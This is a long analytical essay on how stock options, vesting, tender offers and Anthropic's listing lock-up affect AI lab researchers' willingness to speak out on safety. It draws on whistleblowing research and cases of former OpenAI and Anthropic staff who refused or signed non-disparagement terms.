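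Whistleblowing was rarer at companies that granted more stock options. According to Posner (2016), companies where an employee blew the whistle granted options on an average of 1.37% of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44% at companies where nobody did.

Richard Sloan (2016), in a discussion published alongside the study, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. There are other plausible explanations. A company whose shares are overvalued can pay its staff cheaply in options, so it may grant more of them without any thought of whistleblowers. Some of the companies where nobody spoke may have hidden the misreporting better from ordinary staff. The figures are for companies rather than individuals, so they don't show whether the people who spoke had fewer options than the colleagues who kept quiet.

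If owning shares deters employees from speaking out, it should deter them more at Anthropic than at the companies in this study. Posner reported that at misreporting companies where someone blew the whistle, employees held options on an average of 3.47% of the shares. Anthropic's staff held options and units worth roughly 15% of the company at the listing.

But exposing a fraud hurts the share price much more than most criticism does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the news that exposed a fraud. A fall of that size would have cut the value of the invented researcher's holding at the listing by about $8 million. Investors in those companies learned that the accounts they had relied on were false and that the shares had never been worth what they paid. Investors had much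 less to reconsider when Jacob Coxon warned about dangers that Anthropic discusses openly.

Shares could also make people more willing to report wrongdoing. A fraud does less damage if the company stops it early, so an employee who plans to keep her shares should want it stopped. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this reasoning for executives, along with the evidence against it.

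Dyck and colleagues tested a version of the idea. They first found that investors, and the analysts and auditors who serve them, weren't especially likely to expose fraud. They then added employees of companies where the average worker's options were worth more than $6,699 (the top quarter of companies), and the result didn't change. This is weak evidence either way, because $6,699 would give few people a reason to police their employer or protect it.

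The argument depends on how long employees must hold their shares. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) in which managers were less willing to report wrongdoing when they had stock they could sell freely. These managers can sell at a profit before the wrongdoing becomes public, whereas managers who must wait years to sell will probably still own their shares when it does.

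By this reasoning, an AI researcher whose units vest until 2030 has a financial reason to report a flaw that would cause a disaster in 2028, but not if the disaster would come in 2035. She would also do better financially to report the flaw privately, because a public warning could lower the value of her shares even if it led to the same repair.

### Payment for speaking out

Rewards for whistleblowers differ from wealth because an employee, rich or poor, can get one only by speaking up. They still help to show how strongly money affects the decision to speak.

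Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, all of which led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board did. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

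Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often use the False Claims Act, the law behind the drug company cases. It pays them 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In three cases that had settled, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

The study tested two other reasons health care might differ. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud, and the effect remained after accounting for the typical number of management layers in each industry's companies. But the whole sample contained only 27 cases of employee whistleblowing, and it included only discovered frauds. The study also found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections, which Anthropic's staff gained at the listing, had made employees more likely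 to speak. The data ended only two years after the Act passed, so its effects may have come later.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used far more data, covering over 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. After three appeals court decisions made suing more profitable in some parts of the country, courts there received 6.9% more lawsuits. The new cases don't seem to have been frivolous, since the Justice Department investigated for 36.5% longer on average and more cases settled. Employees were also no less likely to raise the matter inside the company first.

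An increase of 6.9% is small compared with the gap between 14% and 41%, but the two studies measured different changes. The court decisions made an existing reward somewhat larger, whereas employees outside health care usually had no prospect of a reward.

The studies also give different impressions of what happens to whistleblowers afterwards. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 14 of the 17 employees whose names became public (82%) said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In the larger study, whistleblowers reported retaliation in 79% of cases, but this included threats and harassment, and employers fired them in only a little over a third.

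Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers for as long as ten years and compared each with someone of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover the larger loss for over 21 years. The study found no meaningful difference in divorces.

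The income figures need some caution because the study used the median income of each whistleblower's neighbourhood rather than their actual pay. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would appear to have lost no income. Of the 89 people the study looked up on a professional networking site, 52% had moved to a job at least as good as their old one, but those whose careers had collapsed may have been less likely to keep a profile there.

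Even if the estimate is right, it leaves out most of what an AI researcher could lose. A fall of 8.6% would cost a staff engineer at Anthropic about $31,000 a year in base pay. The invented researcher's unvested shares were worth more than 500 times that at the listing.

### Experiments on paying whistleblowers

Real whistleblowers choose to speak, so they may differ in many ways from people who stay silent. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) avoided this problem by randomly assigning the conditions in a laboratory game. The 471 participants, recruited at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played members of a company or members of the public. Each company had a manager and two employees. The manager could break the law to double the company's fund, which benefited the employees too but took money from every member of the public.

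Each employee said in advance whether she would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost her $2.50 and led to a fine for the manager. In some sessions she received $5 for reporting, which left her $2.50 better off. In some sessions members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The experiment also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money. The table shows how many of the 206 employees chose to report.

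| Condition | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, faces allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of the harm, faces allowed | 18% | 57% |

Rewards made reporting much more common in three of the four conditions, so money clearly influenced many participants. But even without a reward, some employees in every condition paid to report a crime that had made them richer. They were a minority, but their choice fits the view that belief matters more than money.

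Public judgement lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public didn't know it had been harmed, and raised it by about the same amount when the public did know. This may help explain why researchers feared seeming alarmist before the attack on Hugging Face made the dangers easier for outsiders to see. But the analogy is loose, because $2.50 is far less to risk than a career, and each condition had only about 26 employees.

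Payment can also discourage people from speaking. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. When they had seen examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face, 15% reported an absence without payment, but only 10% did when they were paid for reporting one. They seem to have disliked being paid to harm a colleague. Secure wealth avoids this problem, because a researcher who lives on her savings has not taken money for what she reveals.

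Experiments and surveys may also exaggerate how well anyone can predict who will speak. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. They found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to people's intention to blow the whistle than to whether they actually did it. A researcher who says she would sacrifice her shares, or that she would never risk them, may therefore be mistaken about what she would do.

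### What staff at AI companies report

Some AI employees have worries they could voice. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) reported on a government-commissioned study that found significant concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. It is much harder to find out what stops them from speaking.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit now known as AIWI, has surveyed employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Most didn't know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with the group's founder, Karl Koch. About half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.

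Neither obstacle has much to do with money. An employee with $10 million can be just as unsure whether a strange test result matters. Workers in other industries face similar obstacles. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that the regulator will investigate their reports.

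Fear of retaliation matters too. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper calling for stronger laws, states that anonymous surveys show AI employees fear it. Retaliation could mean dismissal, a missed refresher grant or a manager who stops inviting someone to meetings. A researcher's savings would protect her much better from dismissal than from being left out of meetings.

AIWI has since opened a more detailed anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. It asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies assess concerns and which channels they would use. AIWI has promised to publish a report but doesn't intend to compare companies.

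The survey results will depend heavily on who responds. Frightened employees may avoid even an anonymous survey, while those with grievances may be keen to fill it in. The topics AIWI lists don't include savings or shares. If the survey asked for rough ranges of both, AIWI could check whether people with similar shareholdings but more savings were less afraid. Some employees would refuse to answer, since an unusual holding at a small company might identify them.

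### Comparing researchers with different holdings

No published study appears to have examined how AI researchers' secure wealth or shareholdings relate to how often they dissent. A simple comparison would mislead. For example, researchers who joined Anthropic early tend to be richer than those who joined later, but they also know the founders better, hold more senior jobs and may have joined for different reasons. If they spoke out more often than recent hires, their wealth might not be the cause.

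A company's rules on who can sell shares could provide a fairer test. Anthropic's first tender offer required two years' service, so someone who had worked there for 25 months could sell shares, while a colleague with 23 months could not. A two-month difference in service should hardly affect anyone's beliefs about AI. If those who could sell later signed more critical letters than those who narrowly missed out, that would suggest selling shares makes people more outspoken. But Anthropic was still small in 2023, so there may have been only a few dozen people close enough to the cutoff on either side.

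Most of the research also concerns lawbreaking. An employee who reports a false invoice can point to a law, and an investigator can check whether she is right. A researcher who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous to release often has no such test, and her colleagues may disagree about the same results. Financial security could matter less to her than to the employee, because even if she felt safe enough to speak, she might not be sure enough that she was right.

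Public dissent is easier to count than private objections, but the records are incomplete. Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, so a researcher who matched signatories to their holdings would have to leave out the people most likely to have been afraid.

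## AI researchers who gave up or risked shares in order to speak

A few AI researchers have publicly said roughly what they stood to lose by speaking, so outsiders can examine each person's choice. Part of each loss comes from leaving, because anyone who resigns forfeits unvested equity even if she never criticises the company. Only what she loses, or risks losing, beyond that equity results from speaking.

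### Refusing to sign at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI told departing employees that they could keep their vested units only if they promised never to disparage it, and he refused. That spring, he wrote online that the units were hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times valued them at about $1.7 million, so losing them would have left the family with about $300,000.

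On the logarithmic scale, falling from $2 million to $300,000 is a loss of ln(2/0.3), or 1.90, about ten times the loss of the veteran who gives up $2 million and still has $10 million. If secure wealth alone decided who spoke, Kokotajlo should have been among the last people to refuse. But he told people who worried about him that his family was doing fine. With $300,000 and good job prospects, they may have felt they had enough. If so, the logarithmic loss is larger than the loss he thought he was taking.

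Kokotajlo had no particular accusation ready. He said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, but wasn't sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so his refusal preserved his right to give opinions about the company but not to reveal its secrets. Platformer asked in a headline what he and the other whistleblowers who signed the June 2024 letter weren't saying, and this restriction may be part of the answer.

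On 23 May OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, so refusing to sign cost him nothing, though he couldn't have counted on that in April. If he still held the units in March 2026, they were worth several times as much, because OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold. His case is good evidence of what one person was prepared to lose, but it is a poor guide to what refusing usually costs.

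Kokotajlo has since spoken often. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake people within a few years. In 2026 he told the podcast The Diary of a CEO that there was a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong. *Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026) distinguishes this figure from the chance of human extinction. Kokotajlo could perhaps have said much of this even if he had signed, since a forecast about the whole industry doesn't obviously disparage OpenAI. But signing would have made it much riskier to accuse the company of recklessness, as he did in June 2024.

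Leopold Aschenbrenner also refused to sign, but he turned down an offer of equity rather than risking equity he already owned. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had fired him just before any of his equity would have vested. The company still offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed. OpenAI's promise in May covered only vested units, so he presumably never received that equity. He may have lost more money by refusing than Kokotajlo did, although people usually find it easier to decline a payment than to risk what they already have.

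In the interview, Aschenbrenner gave his account of the dismissal. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later accused him of leaking a document on safety planning, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said the company told him that the warning over the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that he denied the safety document contained sensitive information. Patel suggested that someone who had signed OpenAI's agreement couldn't have given such an interview, and Aschenbrenner replied, "Quite possibly not."

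He had also declined to sign the staff letter supporting Sam Altman in November 2023, despite pressure from colleagues. Nobody was offering him money for silence then, so he may tend to resist pressure of any kind.

Two months after the dismissal, he published a long essay on the future of AI that went viral, then built a hedge fund around its ideas, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2025 the fund was managing about $1.5 billion. Even a 1% annual fee on that would be $15 million, or fifteen times the equity he had turned down. He couldn't have known this when he refused, and hardly any critics will do as well. But a researcher who thinks speaking out will make her famous may see it as a risky investment, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from conviction.

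### Critics who owned shares in the company

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to accept an amicus brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to a case. The lawsuit claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission as a non-profit. The brief accused the company of abandoning the non-profit roots that had attracted the employees to it. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) names all twelve, including Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo. Most had worked on AI safety or policy.

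One of them, Todor Markov, told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. In a declaration to the court, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his role in the exit agreements. He also called OpenAI's charter, its public promise to put safety and humanity's benefit first, a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman, but said that its non-profit would remain and noted that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

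Markov was one of those. A defeat for OpenAI would have reduced his savings but helped his new employer. It might also have raised the value of his Anthropic shares, if he had any. Goldman didn't report whether he did.

The brief probably put less of Markov's money at risk than the size of his holding suggests. If he had $2 million in OpenAI shares and a victory for Musk would have halved their value, a brief that raised Musk's chance of winning by one percentage point would have cost him $10,000 on average. However, he also needed OpenAI's permission to sell shares in its tender offers, and he had just accused its chief executive of lying.

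Less than two weeks later, several of the twelve signed an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure, according to Fortune. Oreskovic (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions* that the company dropped its plan to become an independent for-profit business in early May. The former employees may have contributed to that decision, but state attorneys general were also examining the plan and had far more power over it. When OpenAI restructured that October, the non-profit kept control. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the letter, still called the result "a major loss for the public", though it welcomed the survival of a safety committee that could halt a model's release.

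Markov's shares don't seem to have lost value. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion at the time of the brief to $852 billion eleven months later.

Andrew Ho risked the value of his own shares more directly. He left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and, the next morning, posted advice to his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. He thought the leading laboratories were overvalued, and that the price could plausibly fall by half after a listing but was unlikely to double. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho had about $700,000 in vested OpenAI shares, a huge part of his net worth, which he couldn't sell until after the company's listing and lock-up. If his advice had lowered the price, he could not have sold beforehand.

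But Ho was also starting a company to sell training data to the same laboratories. He argued that their models still lacked judgement about research, and his data was meant to help them improve it, so his criticism also advertised his company. He was warning about share prices, not catastrophe. He is a useful comparison because he talked down the shares that made up most of his wealth without any great moral cause. One person's post seldom moves a valuation, and many people will take that small a risk to give friends advice or promote a business.

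### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. Axios wrote in its headline that he "gave up his equity", but he had worked at Anthropic for four months, and staff there needed six before any shares vested.

The size of Coxon's grant isn't public. Andrew Benson's estimate for people hired in 2026 works out at $7.5 million to $15 million each at the listing price. If Coxon's grant was typical and vested evenly over four years, an eighth of it, worth about $0.9 million to $1.9 million, would have vested after six months, in early November. He could have waited for those shares and still resigned before the listing. To earn the rest, he would have had to stay for years in a job he thought was dangerous.

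He would have lost the same shares if he had resigned without telling anyone why. The lost grant is therefore evidence of how much he wanted to leave, or to leave quickly, and much weaker evidence of how much he would give up to speak. His posts put other things at risk, such as future jobs at the laboratories and the value of the OpenAI shares he kept.

In the posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested they might need to temporarily stop improving their models' capabilities, according to Mint.

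Critics can object that he was predicting misconduct rather than reporting it, although Axios called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, because companies racing each other "have to cut corners". Outsiders could check a report of a skipped test against documents, but they can check his prediction only by waiting, which is little use if he is right. Critics can also object that four months is a short time in which to judge a company, although he had seen much more of OpenAI.

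Another objection is that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that sceptics think AI companies use such warnings to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and he no longer had a stake in Anthropic's valuation, but he still owned OpenAI shares. If frightening predictions push up the value of AI companies generally, he could profit from them.

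The objection that Coxon's posts were meant to promote the shares is weak. The day after the posts, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, a law that would badly damage OpenAI's business. Coxon could have removed the objection entirely by giving the shares away.

### Those who signed or waited

Jacob Hilton left OpenAI in 2023 and said nothing critical about it for a year. After the company released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, he disclosed that he had signed his only to avoid losing his vested equity. He signed the open letter of June 2024 and the court brief of April 2025. His opinion of OpenAI may have worsened in the meantime, but his reason for signing the agreement leaves little doubt that the risk of losing his equity helped to keep him quiet.

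William Saunders, who worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, resigned in February 2024 after three years. When asked why, he said "no comment". That summer he told an interviewer that he hadn't wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI", and accused the company of putting "newer, shinier products" first, according to Futurism's *Safety Theater*. His behaviour suggests that he had signed and was waiting for his release. But a cautious person who had signed nothing might also have taken a few months to decide what to say, so it would be wrong to count Saunders among those who refused.

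Other researchers spoke after their shares were safe. Axios pointed out that people who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years, so their stock had presumably vested. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left in 2023 at 75 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He could already sell his vested shares on the stock market. Hinton fits the argument that wealth frees people to speak, but he was also old enough to retire and too eminent for anyone to damage his career.

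The table separates what each person lost for good from what they put at risk. It leaves out Saunders and Hinton, whose holdings aren't public.

| Person | Forfeited | Risked | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Any unvested OpenAI units | Vested units, at least 85% of his family's wealth | The vested units, after OpenAI's promise |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Close to $1 million in equity that OpenAI offered for his signature | Nothing further that he has disclosed | No OpenAI equity that he has disclosed |
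| Jacob Coxon | His whole Anthropic grant, all of it unvested | OpenAI shares of undisclosed value | The OpenAI shares |
| Todor Markov | Nothing by supporting the brief | OpenAI shares, a large fraction of his savings | The shares, unless he has sold them |
| Andrew Ho | Any unvested OpenAI shares | About $700,000 in vested shares | The vested shares, which he couldn't yet sell |
| Jacob Hilton | Any unvested OpenAI units | Nothing until OpenAI released him | His vested units |

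Of the six, only Aschenbrenner seems to have permanently lost a large sum because he insisted on being free to speak. Kokotajlo was willing to lose more, and Coxon lost his grant by leaving.

### Whether sacrifice makes a warning more believable

People tend to trust a warning more when it costs the speaker something, and up to a point they are right. Suppose half of all critics are sincere and the rest want attention or have a grudge. If 20% of the sincere critics would give up a fortune to speak, but only 1% of the others would, then a critic who does give up a fortune is sincere with probability

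(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 95%.

With the same figures, a critic who gives up nothing still has about a 45% chance of being sincere. Sacrifice is strong evidence of sincerity, but its absence is hardly any evidence of insincerity, because most sincere people wouldn't give up that much either. Dismissing Evan Hubinger's warning because he still works at Anthropic is therefore a mistake.

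The calculation depends on insincere critics being much less willing than sincere ones to give up shares. That is less likely if the sacrifice brings other rewards. When Kokotajlo's refusal became known, some people in AI safety argued that anyone who had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement should be ineligible for senior posts in the field. For a researcher who hoped to lead a safety organisation, refusing to sign would then have been partly a way to advance their career. If 10% of insincere critics would make the sacrifice for such reasons, the 95% in the example falls to 67%.

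A sincere researcher can also be wrong. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million is strong evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI, but it doesn't show that he knows more about how AI will develop. A colleague who kept her shares may have seen the same test results and reached a more accurate conclusion.

Sacrifice may even select for people who overestimate the danger. Suppose that a hundred researchers study the same evidence and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 1% to 70%, with an average of 15%. If researchers give up their shares only when their estimates are above 50%, the public will hear warnings backed by a sacrifice only from people whose estimates are far above the average. Even if they are all sincere, a listener who trusts them most because of what they gave up will end up more frightened than the group as a whole. Kokotajlo's estimate of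 70% and Hubinger's of more than 10%, which he gave while keeping his job, fit this pattern, although they aren't estimates of the same thing.

The opposite bias is at least as plausible. Researchers with millions in shares have a reason to persuade themselves that their work is safe, so the average of 15% may be too low. A person who has given up the money no longer has that reason. Nobody knows how large the two biases are, so listeners can't correct for them. They can do better by asking what a critic saw and whether other insiders confirm it.

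### The people who stayed silent

These cases show that some researchers will risk most of what they own to speak. It is unclear how common such researchers are, because nobody has counted those who had something to say but kept quiet.

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner have said publicly that they refused OpenAI's terms, while hundreds of former employees are thought to have accepted them. Most of those hundreds probably had no serious complaint. If ten of them would have criticised the company without the agreement, then two out of twelve would-be critics refused, or 17%. If 200 would have, the figure is 1%. The public record doesn't rule out either figure, so it doesn't establish how well the threat worked.

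The number of refusals is uncertain too, because someone who declines to sign and then says nothing in public may never appear in a newspaper. Journalists also look for people with dramatic losses, which is why Coxon's missing shares made a headline. A researcher who resigned over safety the day after her shares vested might attract less notice.

Departures from OpenAI's safety staff give a partial idea of how many people leave without much explanation. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up". Some of the 14 or so spoke out, and others took new jobs with little comment. By then OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms, so the agreements can't explain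 all of the continued silence. Some people may have had nothing critical to say, or feared for their next job, or still hoped to sell their units in a tender offer.

OpenAI knows how many departing employees it asked to sign its exit agreement before May 2024 and how many refused. If it published both numbers, outsiders could calculate the refusal rate, but they would still have to ask those who signed whether they had wanted to say anything.

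## What changes when shares can be sold

A researcher can't live on shares that she isn't allowed to sell, however valuable they are. Each sale makes it easier for her to dissent, but if she expects another sale, she has a reason to keep quiet until then.

### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, the company decides who may sell, how much and at what price. American law requires it to keep the offer open for at least 20 working days, while each eligible holder chooses how many shares to sell. If holders offer more than the buyers want, the company normally reduces each holder's sale in proportion.

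The share price in a tender offer usually comes from the latest funding round, though news reports can make it look like a discount. In June 2026 OpenAI was planning a tender offer at a valuation of $730 billion, according to Wilson, though investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. The lower figure excludes both the money those investors put in and the new shares they received, so the price per share is the same and staff would get what the investors had paid.

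Companies also set a minimum period of service or ownership. Anthropic's first tender offer, in 2025, required two years' service. OpenAI's sale that October was open to current and former employees who had held their shares for more than two years, according to CNBC. Shares from a refresher grant that vested a month before a sale would qualify under a service rule if the employee had worked there long enough, but not under an ownership rule.

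Suppose an employee has $5 million in vested shares and $200,000 in savings, and the company lets her sell 20% of the shares. She receives $1 million and keeps $600,000 after tax at 40%, a round figure. A Californian who had owned the shares for over a year might pay a little over a third, and one whose gain was taxed as pay might pay about half.

If she would pay the same tax rate on the rest of her shares, her total wealth after tax is $3.2 million both before and after the sale. Before the sale, losing her shares would have reduced her wealth by ln(3.2/0.2), or 2.77, on the logarithmic scale. Selling a fifth of them quadruples her savings to $0.8 million, so losing the rest would reduce her wealth by ln(3.2/0.8), or 1.39, which is half as much.

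A cap on sales can undo this. Suppose the share price rises fivefold over the next year, making her remaining $4 million of shares worth $20 million. If the company again lets her sell 20%, her loss from dissent stays at 1.39. But if it also limits each person's sales to $2 million, as Anthropic did in 2025, she can sell only a tenth of her shares, and the loss rises to 1.86, giving her more reason to keep quiet after the second sale than after the first.

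### What staff have sold

Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Wilson relayed. More than $9 billion of this went to OpenAI's employees, equal to only about a year and a half of the company's share-based pay at the 2025 rate.

The estimate leaves less than $5 billion for Anthropic's staff and for investors in both companies. Yet Anthropic was ready to buy up to $6 billion of shares from current and former employees in early 2026, according to *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026). Either the estimate missed some sales or staff sold less than the company was willing to buy.

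OpenAI's staff kept shares they could have sold. The company authorised up to $10.3 billion of sales in October 2025, but holders sold only $6.6 billion, as CNBC reported in *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). Some may have wanted to postpone the tax, or may already have sold as much as they needed to. Others probably expected the price to rise, which it did over the next five months.

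The invented Anthropic researcher sold shares from 54,000 options for about $1.3 million in April 2026. They would have brought her $4.4 million at the listing price seven months later. Colleagues who see this learn to keep their shares, which leaves them richer on paper and more dependent on the company.

Beliefs about AI can have the same effect. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 and advised his former colleagues to sell, told Roytburg that most people at the company weren't worried about its spending and thought they were close to building AI that could improve itself. A researcher who expects that may fear it and still expect her shares to rise sharply. If so, some of the most worried researchers will also be among the slowest to turn their shares into secure wealth.

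Companies hold tender offers to satisfy and keep their staff, not to make their critics independent. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-markets data firm Caplight, told The Information that a company whose staff have held vested shares for years comes under a lot of pressure to let them sell. Wilson, writing for personnel managers, presented the sales mainly as a way to keep scarce staff, who may otherwise owe tax on shares they can't sell. An employee who can sell some shares every year has money to fall back on if she speaks out, but she is also less frustrated and has less reason to leave.

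### Different limits for people who had left

OpenAI used to let current employees sell far more equity than former employees could. In at least two tender offers, it capped sales at $10 million for each current employee and $2 million for each former employee, CNBC reported in June 2024. The report came weeks after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which had also let the company bar equity holders from sales.

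A current employee with $10 million in vested shares could therefore sell all of them at once. If she resigned first, and OpenAI held one tender offer a year at a steady price, she would need five years to sell them. The rule applied to everyone who left, whether or not they had criticised the company. But a critic would have depended on managers she had embarrassed to treat her fairly during those five years.

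OpenAI changed the policy later that month, telling shareholders that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). This removed a large penalty for resigning, but it was still only a policy, and a private company can set new terms each time it organises a sale.

### Vested shares that nobody can sell yet

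Under the twelve-month cliff that OpenAI used until 2025, Ho would have left after eight months with no shares. Instead he had about $700,000 in vested shares that he couldn't yet sell. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg. If the two-year ownership rule still applied, even his oldest shares wouldn't have qualified for a tender offer until late 2027.

OpenAI had made it much quicker to earn shares without making it equally quick to sell them. Ho's shares were vested, so he could keep them if he left the company, but he couldn't use them to pay rent or a lawyer. He posted his warning the day after a sell-off had pushed the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, into a correction, usually a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. If the price of his shares halved, as he warned it could, he would lose about $350,000 because he couldn't sell them first.

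Being shut out of sales did give him one kind of freedom, because a company can't punish a critic by excluding him from a tender offer he was already barred from. The threat of exclusion is much stronger against someone who left after four years with $10 million in shares and expects to sell some of them every autumn.

### Anthropic's lock-up

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document an American company must publish before it lists. In an amendment on 10 November, it proposed to sell 825 million shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), but it eventually sold 980 million. It became the first developer of the most advanced AI models to list on a stock market, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

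The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those that staff could receive from options and restricted stock units, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic releases them in stages. The table combines MarketWatch's figures from the final prospectus with the schedule that Financial Express took from the November amendment.

| Release | Who can sell | Maximum number of shares |
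|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Current and former employees, and directors and officers other than the founders, up to 10% of their holdings | 315 million |
| 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February | Mainly investors with small stakes | 1.3 billion in total |
| Two trading days after the annual results | Employees, up to another 35%, and other holders | 1.7 billion |
| After the next quarter's results, or by 17 May 2027 | Most remaining holders; founders, up to 29% of their holdings | 3 billion |
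| After the third-quarter results, or by 18 November 2027 | Founders and some large investors, for the rest | 1.9 billion |

Smaller releases fall between these dates. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes the 15 December release as being for investors who own less than 0.5% of the company, so most employees probably gain nothing from it. A listing also doesn't make shares vest sooner. In *shares eligible for future sale*, part of the law firm Cooley's model wording for prospectuses, the shares a company registers for its staff remain subject to vesting and lock-up agreements.

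The invented researcher's position changes greatly from stage to stage. The next table shows that position, assuming she sells everything she can at each stage, the price stays at $83 and she receives no new grants. The sums are before tax, and the last column assumes that she would lose everything she hasn't sold if she dissented.

| Stage | Secure wealth | Wealth at stake | Loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
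| At the listing, before selling | $1.3 million | $41 million | 3.5 |
| After the first-day sale | $3.8 million | $39 million | 2.4 |
| After the sale that follows the annual results | $12 million | $30 million | 1.2 |
| May 2027, with all vested shares sold | $32 million | $11 million | 0.3 |

Six months after the listing, she would be nearly as free as the veteran with $10 million in savings, whose loss was 0.18. No tender offer could have made her this free, because each let her sell only a small part of her holding. The $11 million still at stake would all be unvested.

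The price has moved too much for anyone to count on these sums. Anthropic's shares first closed below $83 on 24 November and fell as low as $73.85 the next day, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). On 1 December they closed at $110.76. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at an average of $90.60, according to *Anthropic Aktie* on the German site AktienCheck. He received about $75 million and would have received nearly $17 million more if he had waited two trading days.

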